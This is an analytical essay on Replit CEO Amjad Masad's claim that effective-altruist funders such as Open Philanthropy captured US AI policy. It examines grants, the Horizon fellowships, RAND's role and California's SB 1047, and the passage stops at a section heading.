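# Amjad Masad on effective altruism's influence over AI policy

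## The money behind AI safety policy in Washington

Amjad Masad is the chief executive of Replit, which makes coding tools. He argues that a movement of believers in AI catastrophe, funded by billionaires, is writing AI regulation, and that the result is regulatory capture. He made this argument most fully to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in August 2024. By then, the movement's largest funder had been paying for policy work in Washington for about five years.

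Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good. It developed in Oxford and Silicon Valley in the 2010s. Matsakis (2023) recounts in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that its followers began with causes such as global poverty and animal welfare and only later turned to humanity's long-term future. Many hold some form of longtermism, the view that we should give heavy weight to how our actions affect people in the far future. On that view, an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future) outweighs most other problems, and many followers came to see advanced AI as a leading source of such risk.

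The main grantmaker in this world was Open Philanthropy. It started as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff research and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It had helped the couple give over $4 billion across all causes, according to the announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its staff compare causes by how many people a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much additional money would help. AI risk did well on the first two. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, two of its executives, Berger and Oehlsen, recall that few philanthropists worked on the problem when they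 began in 2015. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as disruptive as the Industrial Revolution would arrive by 2036.

According to Matsakis, Open Philanthropy had spent a total of more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI by October 2023. Annual spending has since exceeded that total. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with spending on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (roughly, training and recruiting people), so they are a poor guide to spending on policy. The largest single AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organisation for research on making AI systems behave as intended.

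### Two meanings of capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for regulatory capture: a policy goes against the public interest, and industry influence on policymakers brought it about. A lot of money from one source does not meet these conditions by itself, nor does a rule that happens to help large firms but that they did not influence. In the best-known version of capture, described by the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms back strict rules, such as licensing, because the rules keep newcomers out. Firms can also capture a regulator by weakening its rules. The 17 policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about weak or absent AI regulation, and about regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others.

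Ideological capture means bending regulation to serve one group's beliefs, whether or not the group gains money. Isaac Barnes May, a legal scholar at Yale, makes this case against effective altruists and related groups in *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (Canopy Forum, 2025). He fears that the experts who cite one another, run the conferences and sit on company boards all belong to one community, while the public knows them only as AI researchers. He also argues that their beliefs meet a test for religion that American courts have used since 1979, and that officials should listen to them as they would to a church, with their premises stated openly.

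The religious part of May's argument is weak. He concedes that the movement has no trained clergy, and he gives no count to support his claim that many effective altruists believe we live in a computer simulation. His point about disclosure does not depend on that part. An official who takes advice on AI has reason to want to know if five apparently independent experts share a set of assumptions, whether or not a court would call those assumptions religious.

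Regulatory capture and ideological capture require different evidence. To show regulatory capture, a critic has to identify a firm that gains from a policy and trace the policy to that firm's influence. A charge of ideological capture requires showing only that one group's beliefs crowd out others and that the public is worse off as a result. Money from a donor with no stake in AI companies could support only the ideological charge. Moskovitz did have a stake, which is why the 2023 reporting mattered so much.

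### The Politico investigation

Politico published that reporting in October 2023 as *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. Horizon recruits people with technical training as fellows and pays their salaries while they work in government offices and think tanks, as a 1970 federal law allows. More than a dozen fellows were in place at the time. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked or had worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and on two congressional committees with a large role in AI rules.

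Horizon accounted for a small share of the money. The table lists the main grants reported in Politico's article, and the exact sum for Horizon's first fellows comes from Open Philanthropy's grant record.

| Recipient | Grant | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for AI safety work | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million, then $42 million | before its 2019 launch; 2021 |
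| The fellowship that became Horizon's | $2,869,940 | January 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised a public letter on extinction risk | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| RAND, a large policy research institute | $5.5 million for AI risk, $10 million for biosecurity | April and May 2023 |

The article linked the money to law through licensing, the proposal that companies should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had just included it in a legislative framework. Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET and by then the head of RAND, had recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing plan to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked the recipients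 not to post it publicly online. A RAND spokesperson confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

There were also ties to AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software firm Asana in 2016, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Matheny was a trustee of the body Anthropic had set up to oversee its long-term mission.

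These salaries, placements, grants and personal ties are documented, but the claim that they amount to control of policy is an inference. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, predicted that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply and that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest in fellows working on subjects in which their funder had its own interests. Neither cited a clause that a fellow had written because a donor wanted it. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' tasks, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. But Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI, and the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and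 science funding.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the group played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He called the suggestion of a financial motive misguided and said the OpenAI money was a grant, with no equity attached. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. That reply is in some tension with an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, which invited candidates who shared the group's interest in global catastrophic risks but also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview.

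Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's budget still came from its first patron, but tax filings give part of the answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on those filings, lists about $30 million in recorded gifts from 2022 to 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. More than half of the total came through donor-advised funds, which pass on gifts under the fund's own name, so the original donors remain unknown. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts placements in nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones, and mentions fellows who have argued in print against apocalyptic views of AI.

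People disagreed about who would gain from licensing. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller developers, whose systems are less dangerous. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, countered that any limit on who may build "risky" AI would favour the companies already in front. They can both be right, because a start-up that never builds a frontier model would avoid the burden, while one that hopes to overtake OpenAI would face it just as it became a serious rival. The companies disagreed too. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". If the network aimed to serve Anthropic, it was therefore promoting a policy that one of the company's own founders opposed.

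Congress did not adopt licensing, but President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in late October 2023, is better evidence of influence. In a critical letter to RAND, the Senate Commerce Committee cited further Politico reporting that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts for the order. The committee also said the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. RAND's spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Even by that account, people at an institute with Open Philanthropy money helped shape federal policy. To call this regulatory capture, one would also have to show that they were acting for AI companies, and RAND says its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions.

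The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while in the White House, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET, and that Buchanan then helped design limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic later lobbied to keep such limits. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The article acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. Such giving can amplify a view without anyone taking orders, which fits ideological capture better than commercial capture. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth a reported $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

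### One network, or several?

Raji described the effective altruists in Washington as "so organized" and "so homogenous in their ideology". If so, they should have favoured the Center for AI Policy, which opened in June 2023 to lobby Congress for binding safety law. Its staff said openly that they were motivated by catastrophic risk. Their model bill of April 2024 proposed licensing the most advanced AI. A 2025 revision, meant to appeal more to Republicans, relied on private auditors but still let a government office block the release of a system. In two years the staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices.

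The Center needed about $1.6 million a year, less than 0.5% of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, applied for funding for that year from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several other usual donors, and they all turned him down. By May the Center had about $150,000 left, and it closed later that year. Some donors had told Green-Lowe that other projects looked more promising, or that politics no longer seemed a good route to AI safety. Former staff partly blamed the Center's own hasty hiring and internal disagreements, and partly blamed funders who prefer research to lobbying. American tax rules also make it harder for foundations to pay for lobbying, so donors who refused did not necessarily dislike the bill.

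Still, a network determined to license AI companies would hardly have let its most outspoken lobbyists shut down for lack of so small a sum. But the episode also suggests that the circle of funders is fairly closed. One of the reasons Green-Lowe heard was that third parties had advised against funding the Center, and once a handful of funders had lost interest, it had few others to ask.

In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Open Philanthropy's staff described the group and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and asked other donors to correct their blind spots. Longview, one of the larger alternatives, directed a little over $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures did not see itself as the right funder for some right-of-centre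 advocacy on AI, though his team recommended such work to other donors. He also wrote of "plenty of internal disagreement" among his colleagues over which grants to recommend. Open Philanthropy's grantees disagree too. One found that language models could help untrained people to develop pathogens, while another, RAND, found that current models added little to the risk of a biological attack.

Some of the newer groups in Washington did not depend on this money at first. Eric Gastfriend told Matsakis that he was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and Daniel Colson started the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute with anonymous donors from technology and finance. Yet Gastfriend had co-founded an EA student group at Harvard, and Colson had once been an active leader in the movement. Their shared background is more informative than their funding, and it supports a charge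 about ideas more than one about profit.

### The funder's stated aims

In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Coefficient Giving leaders Berger and Oehlsen call scientific and technological progress one of the best ways to improve human lives, and they expect AI's median outcome to be good, probably very good. They put most of their AI money into preventing the worst outcomes because they think companies already have ample reason to speed AI up but too little reason to make it safe. They also argue that safety helps a technology spread, citing the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, after which public fear stopped new nuclear plants in the United States for decades.

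They grant that caution can also do harm. They again cite nuclear power, along with ethics boards that delay low-risk research for months and environmental reviews that block clean energy. Their giving partly reflects this view. They have paid for campaigns to loosen limits on house-building, and in 2025 they launched a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress.

Berger and Oehlsen want AI laws to be proportionate to the risk, and they often find proposals aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. This is awkward for Masad's argument, since a funder that wants fewer rules for ordinary software is hard to portray as an enemy of innovation. Their position does support Raji's complaint, because the funder gives lower priority to the harms she wanted Congress to address first. Coefficient Giving has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. He was previously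 at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes faster innovation and that Open Philanthropy had supported.

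## What Masad argued in August 2024

Carlson released his interview with Masad, Tucker on X's *Amjad Masad* (2024), on 1 August 2024, ten months after the Politico investigation. In 113 minutes, Masad cited none of the grant records above and named neither Open Philanthropy nor any of the think tanks it funded. He said that a small group came to believe AI would kill everyone, won over some very rich people and then went into politics.

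Masad claimed that there is an "organized effort to scare people about AI". Some efforts are certainly organised. The Center for AI Safety planned its 2023 letter on extinction risk as a campaign and wanted readers to be alarmed. But the phrase also suggests that few people would worry about AI if nobody had paid to frighten them, which is harder to accept. Two weeks before the broadcast, Fortune (2024) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the supporters of SB 1047, a contested California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models. Both men helped to develop the methods behind today's AI, and they went public with their fears in 2023 after seeing what the newest language models could do.

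### From a mailing list to effective altruism

Masad traced the fear to the extropians, a mostly Californian movement that formed around 1990. Its members expected technology to free people from ageing, scarcity and the limits of the human brain, and they argued about this on an email list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, joined the list as a teenager. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build an AI more intelligent than any human. Within a few years he concluded that such a system would probably kill everyone, because nobody knew how to give it goals that were safe for people. He then turned to teaching people how to reason. His essays became the core of the website LessWrong, which opened in 2009, and in 2012 some of his associates set up the Center for Applied Rationality to run workshops. Masad described effective altruism as an offshoot of this rationalist community.

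Most of that is accurate. The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode on the history of the movement, also starts with the extropians and describes how Yudkowsky went from wanting to speed AI up to wanting to stop it. Émile Torres, a philosopher who left effective altruism, gave a similar history to Nonzero in December 2023. Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many people in this group want AI to go faster, so extropian roots are a poor guide to what anyone now thinks about regulation.

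Masad's account is wrong about the link to effective altruism. The movement has its own roots in moral philosophy and the evaluation of charities. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries have a duty to help the distant poor, much as a passer-by has a duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond. Two former hedge-fund analysts founded GiveWell in 2007. In 2009 Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both at Oxford, started Giving What We Can, whose members promise a tenth of their income to effective charities. Mounk, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, introduces MacAskill as a moral philosopher and a co-founder of the movement. None of these people needed Yudkowsky to get started. The movement also never dropped its first concerns. In Making Sense's *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026), MacAskill and the host, Sam Harris, discuss global health and animal welfare as standard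 causes alongside pandemics and AI.

The two communities did mix early. Many LessWrong readers became effective altruists, and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to make existential risk an academic subject, had written on the extropian list in the 1990s. "Merger" would be a better word than "offshoot". The difference also matters for the funding, because Moskovitz and Tuna, the largest funders of AI safety, came to effective altruism through GiveWell's research into malaria nets and cash transfers.

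Masad had discussed some of these subjects before, probably in early 2023, as the guest on *Disenfranchised men, AI Doomerism, and the Problems with Effective Altruism*, the tenth episode of Turpentine's podcast Moment of Zen. One chapter covered a different proposed ancestry, "from New Atheism to SJ to EA to AI Safety", where SJ stands for social justice. Others covered the reasons for effective altruism's popularity in Silicon Valley and entryism, the practice of joining an institution to change it from inside.

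### The arithmetic of the far future

Masad's moral objection to the movement was that longtermist sums can justify almost anything. A worked example shows what he had in mind. Suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that some project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. The expected number of lives saved is the product of the two:

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000,000 lives

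Suppose also that the project costs $1 billion. GiveWell estimates that its best charities save a life for very roughly $5,000, so the same money would save about 200,000 people there. In expectation, the project saves five times as many, although it will almost certainly make no difference. A trillion is also a cautious figure. Bostrom used ten thousand trillion in a 2013 paper, and with that number the project would save more lives in expectation than malaria nets even if its probability of success were far smaller.

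Philosophers call this problem, in which tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate every decision, fanaticism. The reasoning is also hard to apply, because nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction, so whoever supplies the estimate largely decides the answer. Critics cite the real case of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became one of the movement's biggest donors and spoke openly of taking huge gambles for the sake of expected value. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

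One of effective altruists' two main replies is that moral constraints still apply. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that calculations in favour of doing harm for a greater good are almost never correct in practice, and that such harm is plausibly wrong even when they are. On this view, donors can use calculations to decide where to send money, but not to justify theft or lies. This answers the accusation that longtermism excuses crime, but it does much less to answer Masad's political worry, because lobbying for a strict AI law breaks no moral rule. An honest longtermist could still press for a policy that burdens people alive now for benefits that depend on a guess.

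The other reply is that concern about AI does not depend on longtermism. About 8 billion people are alive today. Counting only them, if $1 billion of safety work lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by one in ten thousand, it would save an expected 800,000 lives at $1,250 each, which is less than malaria nets cost per life saved. With the one-in-a-million figure, however, the same money would save only 8,000 lives at $125,000 each, far more than the nets cost. So the reply works only for someone who thinks that the danger is substantial and that the money can noticeably reduce it, as many effective altruists do. Open Philanthropy's one-in-ten estimate for hugely disruptive AI by 2036 is far higher than the minute probabilities in the trillion-lives example. For them the disagreement with Masad is mostly about what AI will be able to do, and only secondarily about ethics.

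### Donors, lobbyists and Altman's dismissal

Masad argued that the believers persuaded billionaires to fund them and that the group now lobbies in Washington and California. This is accurate as a bare description, and Open Philanthropy's grants and the Horizon fellowships fit it. In California, Fortune reported, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, backed SB 1047. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, responded "EA just doing EA things" to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to the movement, some of them funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

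"Persuaded" also seems to be the right word for the largest donor, Dustin Moskovitz. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* that he stepped down as chief executive of Asana partly to give more time to philanthropy and AI safety. That is more consistent with conviction than with a plan to protect an investment.

Masad also brought up Sam Altman's dismissal as head of OpenAI in November 2023, which was reversed within five days. The episode is weaker evidence of effective altruists seizing control of a company than it first appears. Four directors voted Altman out, and two of them had ties to the movement: Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, and Tasha McCauley. The other two, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, had no comparable role in it, and Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of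 a pattern of lying. The board said publicly that it removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI found that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety were not the cause.

Even if the dismissal was the movement's work, it fits poorly with Masad's conclusion that believers and AI companies end up helping each other. Two people close to the movement had tried to remove the industry's best-known executive, and the company's staff and investors had defeated them.

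### True believers and those who profit

Masad called the activists "true believers" and did not accuse them of acting for money. He also said he thought Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, meant well. He argued that companies could steer sincere people towards rules that shut out competitors. This argument links the two kinds of capture, since the believers' pressure on lawmakers gives the firms a market that newcomers cannot enter.

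Economists have a model for alliances of this sort. In 1983 Bruce Yandle described how laws against selling alcohol on Sundays survived in the American South. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they closed legal shops one day a week and sent customers their way. A politician could take the bootleggers' support while repeating the Baptists' arguments in public. The two groups didn't have to meet or approve of each other, as long as they wanted the same rule.

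Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had already applied this idea to AI by June 2023, when Fortune (2023) discussed his essay on the firm's website, a16z. He called the Baptists naive and the bootleggers cynical, and warned that the bootleggers tend to win, which results in a cartel. He added that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too. That claim goes too far and is less fair to the activists than Masad's version. The same reasoning would make every paid advocate a profiteer, including the people Andreessen's firm pays to argue against regulation.

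Masad's claim is also harder to prove. In Yandle's model, a firm only has to benefit from a rule and lend it some support. Masad's word was closer to "steer", which means that a company changed what the believers asked for. The evidence on licensing is enough for Yandle's model, because Altman and the people drafting the plans wanted the same rule, but nobody has produced a document showing that OpenAI shaped those plans.

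The model also fits the opponents of regulation. Andreessen Horowitz holds stakes in many AI start-ups, including Replit, according to Freethink, an online magazine that interviewed Masad around the time of the broadcast. Replit builds its coding tools on language models, so it gains when many companies compete to supply those models. Masad may sincerely believe what he says about open competition, but his company also stands to profit from it.

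In that Freethink interview he was blunter about motives. He said some of the people who compare AI to nuclear weapons do it "to encourage regulatory capture and overregulation so that they can win". "They" can only be competitors in the AI business, and he did not mention effective altruism. He took the commercial argument further that October, in a conversation that Friedman (2024) published two months later in *The personal software revolution*. Masad said that competition squeezes profit margins, so every business looks for a moat. Some moats are fairly innocent, such as the high fees Amazon charges customers to move their data to another cloud provider. Regulation can also be a moat, because nobody new can enter if compliance costs enough. "Regulatory capture is a very profitable strategy," he said, and large AI companies acting rationally might well invite it.

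That is almost exactly Stigler's theory, which doesn't require any believers. Masad combined the two halves only when speaking to Carlson. He does not name Open Philanthropy, Horizon or RAND in any known interview or X post from before 2025. People who cite him as a critic of those organisations are adding the names themselves.

### Whether the fear is justified

Masad also conceded to Carlson that the cult-like behaviour he saw in the rationalist community did not make its arguments wrong. He was right, because a group can hold strange seminars and still be correct about AI. So neither the history nor the psychology can show that the danger is imaginary. To show that, he needed a claim about the technology itself.

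Masad claimed that the models of 2024 could not deal with problems unlike those in their training data. As evidence he cited ARC, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy. GPT-4o, one of the best models available that summer, solved fewer than one in ten when simply asked, though in June a researcher named Ryan Greenblatt had reached about 50% on a public set by having it write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. Less than five months after the broadcast, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. Models have since passed 90% and have largely solved a harder edition from 2025. Masad had noticed the trend by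 October 2024, when he told Friedman that reasoning was still the main bottleneck for coding agents but that models had recently begun to make plausible plans. Replit had just launched a product that relied on this ability. Masad still thought that AI automates what is common in its training data and leaves creative work to people. That view may survive in some form, but within months the inability to solve new puzzles was no longer a good reason to dismiss the risk.

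Masad complained to Freethink that nobody could explain how a neural network running on a computer would suddenly kill anyone. Better puzzle scores do not explain that or prove that it will happen, but they remove the most concrete reason he had given for not looking for an explanation.

### What he wanted instead

Masad based his positive case on open source, small firms and distrust of the state. He told Carlson that government was the most likely abuser of powerful AI. If so, rules that leave a few licensed companies in charge of the technology are dangerous even when they work as intended, because a government can pressure a few firms much more easily than thousands. He wanted many people to have the models and be able to alter them. Speaking with Friedman, he praised the freedom to download the trained parameters of Meta's Llama and question an uncensored version. He also called the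 nation state one of the more brutal institutions humans have created.

Masad supports some regulation, unlike many of Andreessen's admirers. He told Friedman that markets can be destructive, and gave the example of cottonseed oil, a waste product of cotton farming that Procter & Gamble sold to the public as food. He thought government was a blunt tool for such cases but accepted that some of them need it. After reports that Israel had used AI to help choose bombing targets in Gaza, he told Freethink that international law should restrict AI weapons, and complained that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from the subject. He also wanted clear rules for AI in power plants and water systems, where a system that is right 99% of the time can still cause a disaster. He thought governments should regulate these uses of AI but not the underlying models.

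That line is hard to enforce, because inspectors can visit a power station but can't see what someone does at home with a downloaded model, and the developer can't take the model back after release. People who fear that AI will help amateurs make pathogens therefore want checks on the model itself before it is released. Masad's answer depends on his view that an overly powerful state is much more dangerous than a malicious individual. Someone who ranks those dangers the other way could accept everything he says about competition and still want the checks.

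Masad objected to SB 1047 because it put duties on the developers of models. He attacked the bill on Carlson's programme but was less prominent in the organised campaign against it. He is not among the 228 signatories of the *Open Letter* that asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

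## California's SB 1047 as a test of the charge

The charge is easier to check against SB 1047 than against federal policy, because the bill's drafts, sponsors and lists of supporters are public. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten rounds of amendment between those dates, so people arguing about the bill were often arguing about different versions.

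### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), put duties on developers of "covered models", defined as models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million worth of computing power. The leading models of the time had used roughly a tenth as many operations, so none yet qualified.

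Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such a harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation did harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations.

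A separate rule dealt with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible.

| | February 2024 | Committee text, June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Unchanged |
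| Fine-tuned copies | No threshold | New covered model at 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, plus a $10 million floor |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Certificate before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit, from 2026 |
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Same, under a five-member board | Existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
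| False statements | Perjury | Perjury | Existing law on false filings |

The February version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), set no minimum cost for the models it covered. It also covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because training methods keep improving, that version could have covered a small company a few years later if its models caught up with the best of 2024. Start-ups had good reason to object to it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) sets out the June changes. Nathan Calvin listed the August changes on behalf of a sponsor in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and most of them eased the requirements on developers.

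### Who wrote it

Wiener got the idea at San Francisco gatherings where researchers and entrepreneurs talked about AI risk. Scott Alexander, the rationalist blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten, says a former girlfriend explained the subject to a state senator, who took it seriously. Wiener published a bill of intent in 2023 and then asked three groups to help him turn it into law: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's centre; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups.

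The accounts of the drafting differ mainly in tone. Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told 80,000 Hours, a podcast aligned with effective altruism, that the sponsors supplied technical detail and that Wiener himself was closely involved in the specifics. Dean Ball wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the centre had drafted the bill "in all but name". Alexander, who wanted the bill to pass, agreed that much of its content came from the three sponsors. Outside sponsors often draft bills in California, and the legislator then decides what to keep.

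By Ball's count, Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety nearly $10 million. It had also funded several of the 36 other organisations that had registered support by June, including Redwood Research, FAR AI and the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme. But the 36 also included the California council of the service workers' union SEIU and the Latino Community Foundation, neither of which is part of the effective altruism movement. Alexander joked that Economic Security "isn't part of our conspiracy". So Masad was right that people with EA money helped to write an AI law. He also claimed that AI companies would profit from it.

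### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Masad's most specific allegation to Carlson was that Hendrycks had co-founded a company that could profit from the bill's audit clause, though Masad added that he did not know for sure. He took the story from an article by Brandon Gorrell published on 19 July 2024 in Pirate Wires, an online magazine about technology and politics. The company, Gray Swan, had launched three days earlier with Shade, which probes AI models for weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist misuse. Gorrell argued that Hendrycks might make money from a market he had helped to create, and that his company's tools might become the standard by which regulators judged a model safe.

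At that date the bill would have required outside audits from 2028. The February draft had left such audits to the developer's judgement, and the Assembly's privacy committee had made them mandatory only about a month earlier, in June. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the same committee added compulsory audits to Wiener's next AI bill a year later. It is therefore unlikely that Hendrycks had the clause added to benefit Gray Swan, although he did testify for the bill on 2 July, when the clause was in it.

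Hendrycks replied that an auditor, like an accountant, would check whether a company had done what it said it had done, not whether its tests were good enough. The final text supports him, since auditors would report on the developer's compliance and internal controls. Gorrell answered that even an accountant needs data, which a tool like Shade could supply. He also noted that Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", a grander title than the "advisor" Hendrycks used in his replies. Gorrell's argument was stronger, because any law that obliges companies to test their models increases the demand for testing tools, whoever does the audits. Hendrycks therefore had a conflict of interest for as long as he held shares in Gray Swan.

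On 25 July, a week before Carlson released his interview with Masad, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company also said that it took no position on the bill and would not design products to meet the audit requirements. Alexander later put the value of the equity at about $20 million and wrote that Hendrycks had given it away. Pirate Wires deserves some credit for the divestment, but Hendrycks is a poor example of someone lobbying for profit, because he gave up his shares while the bill was still moving through the legislature.

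### Where the companies stood

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz opposed it loudly, and Y Combinator circulated a protest letter from start-up founders in June. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI was likely to train covered models. TIME reported that Hendrycks was xAI's safety adviser, and Alexander gives him much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. But Musk had his own history on the subject, having signed a public letter in 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

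Three of the largest developers tried to stop the bill, which is hard to reconcile with Masad's theory. If the largest developers had steered the believers towards a law that shut out competitors, they should have wanted it to pass. Alexander wrote that their opposition proved the critics "exactly wrong". That is a little too strong, because a company can oppose a law that would hurt it and still suffer less than its smaller rivals. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose backers include Google and Amazon, made a similar argument when it warned the privacy committee that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies. But it would be odd for a group with those backers to oppose a bill because it favored them.

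Anthropic is a harder case. It was neutral at first and offered to support the bill if Wiener made certain changes. It doubted, for example, that California could build a competent new regulator, and it wanted penalties to follow actual harm. In August, Wiener dropped the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limited most penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener had made a good fraction of the changes Anthropic wanted, though the state's budget deficit was another reason to drop the regulator. Alexander counts Anthropic among the eventual supporters, but the company was more guarded in its letter to Newsom, where it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

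So one AI company did shape the text, but it pushed for lighter duties for every developer, including any newcomer that might later train a covered model. People who wanted a stricter bill could call this weakening of the rules a form of capture, but it is nearly the opposite of the moat Masad described.

### Would the bill have reached Replit?

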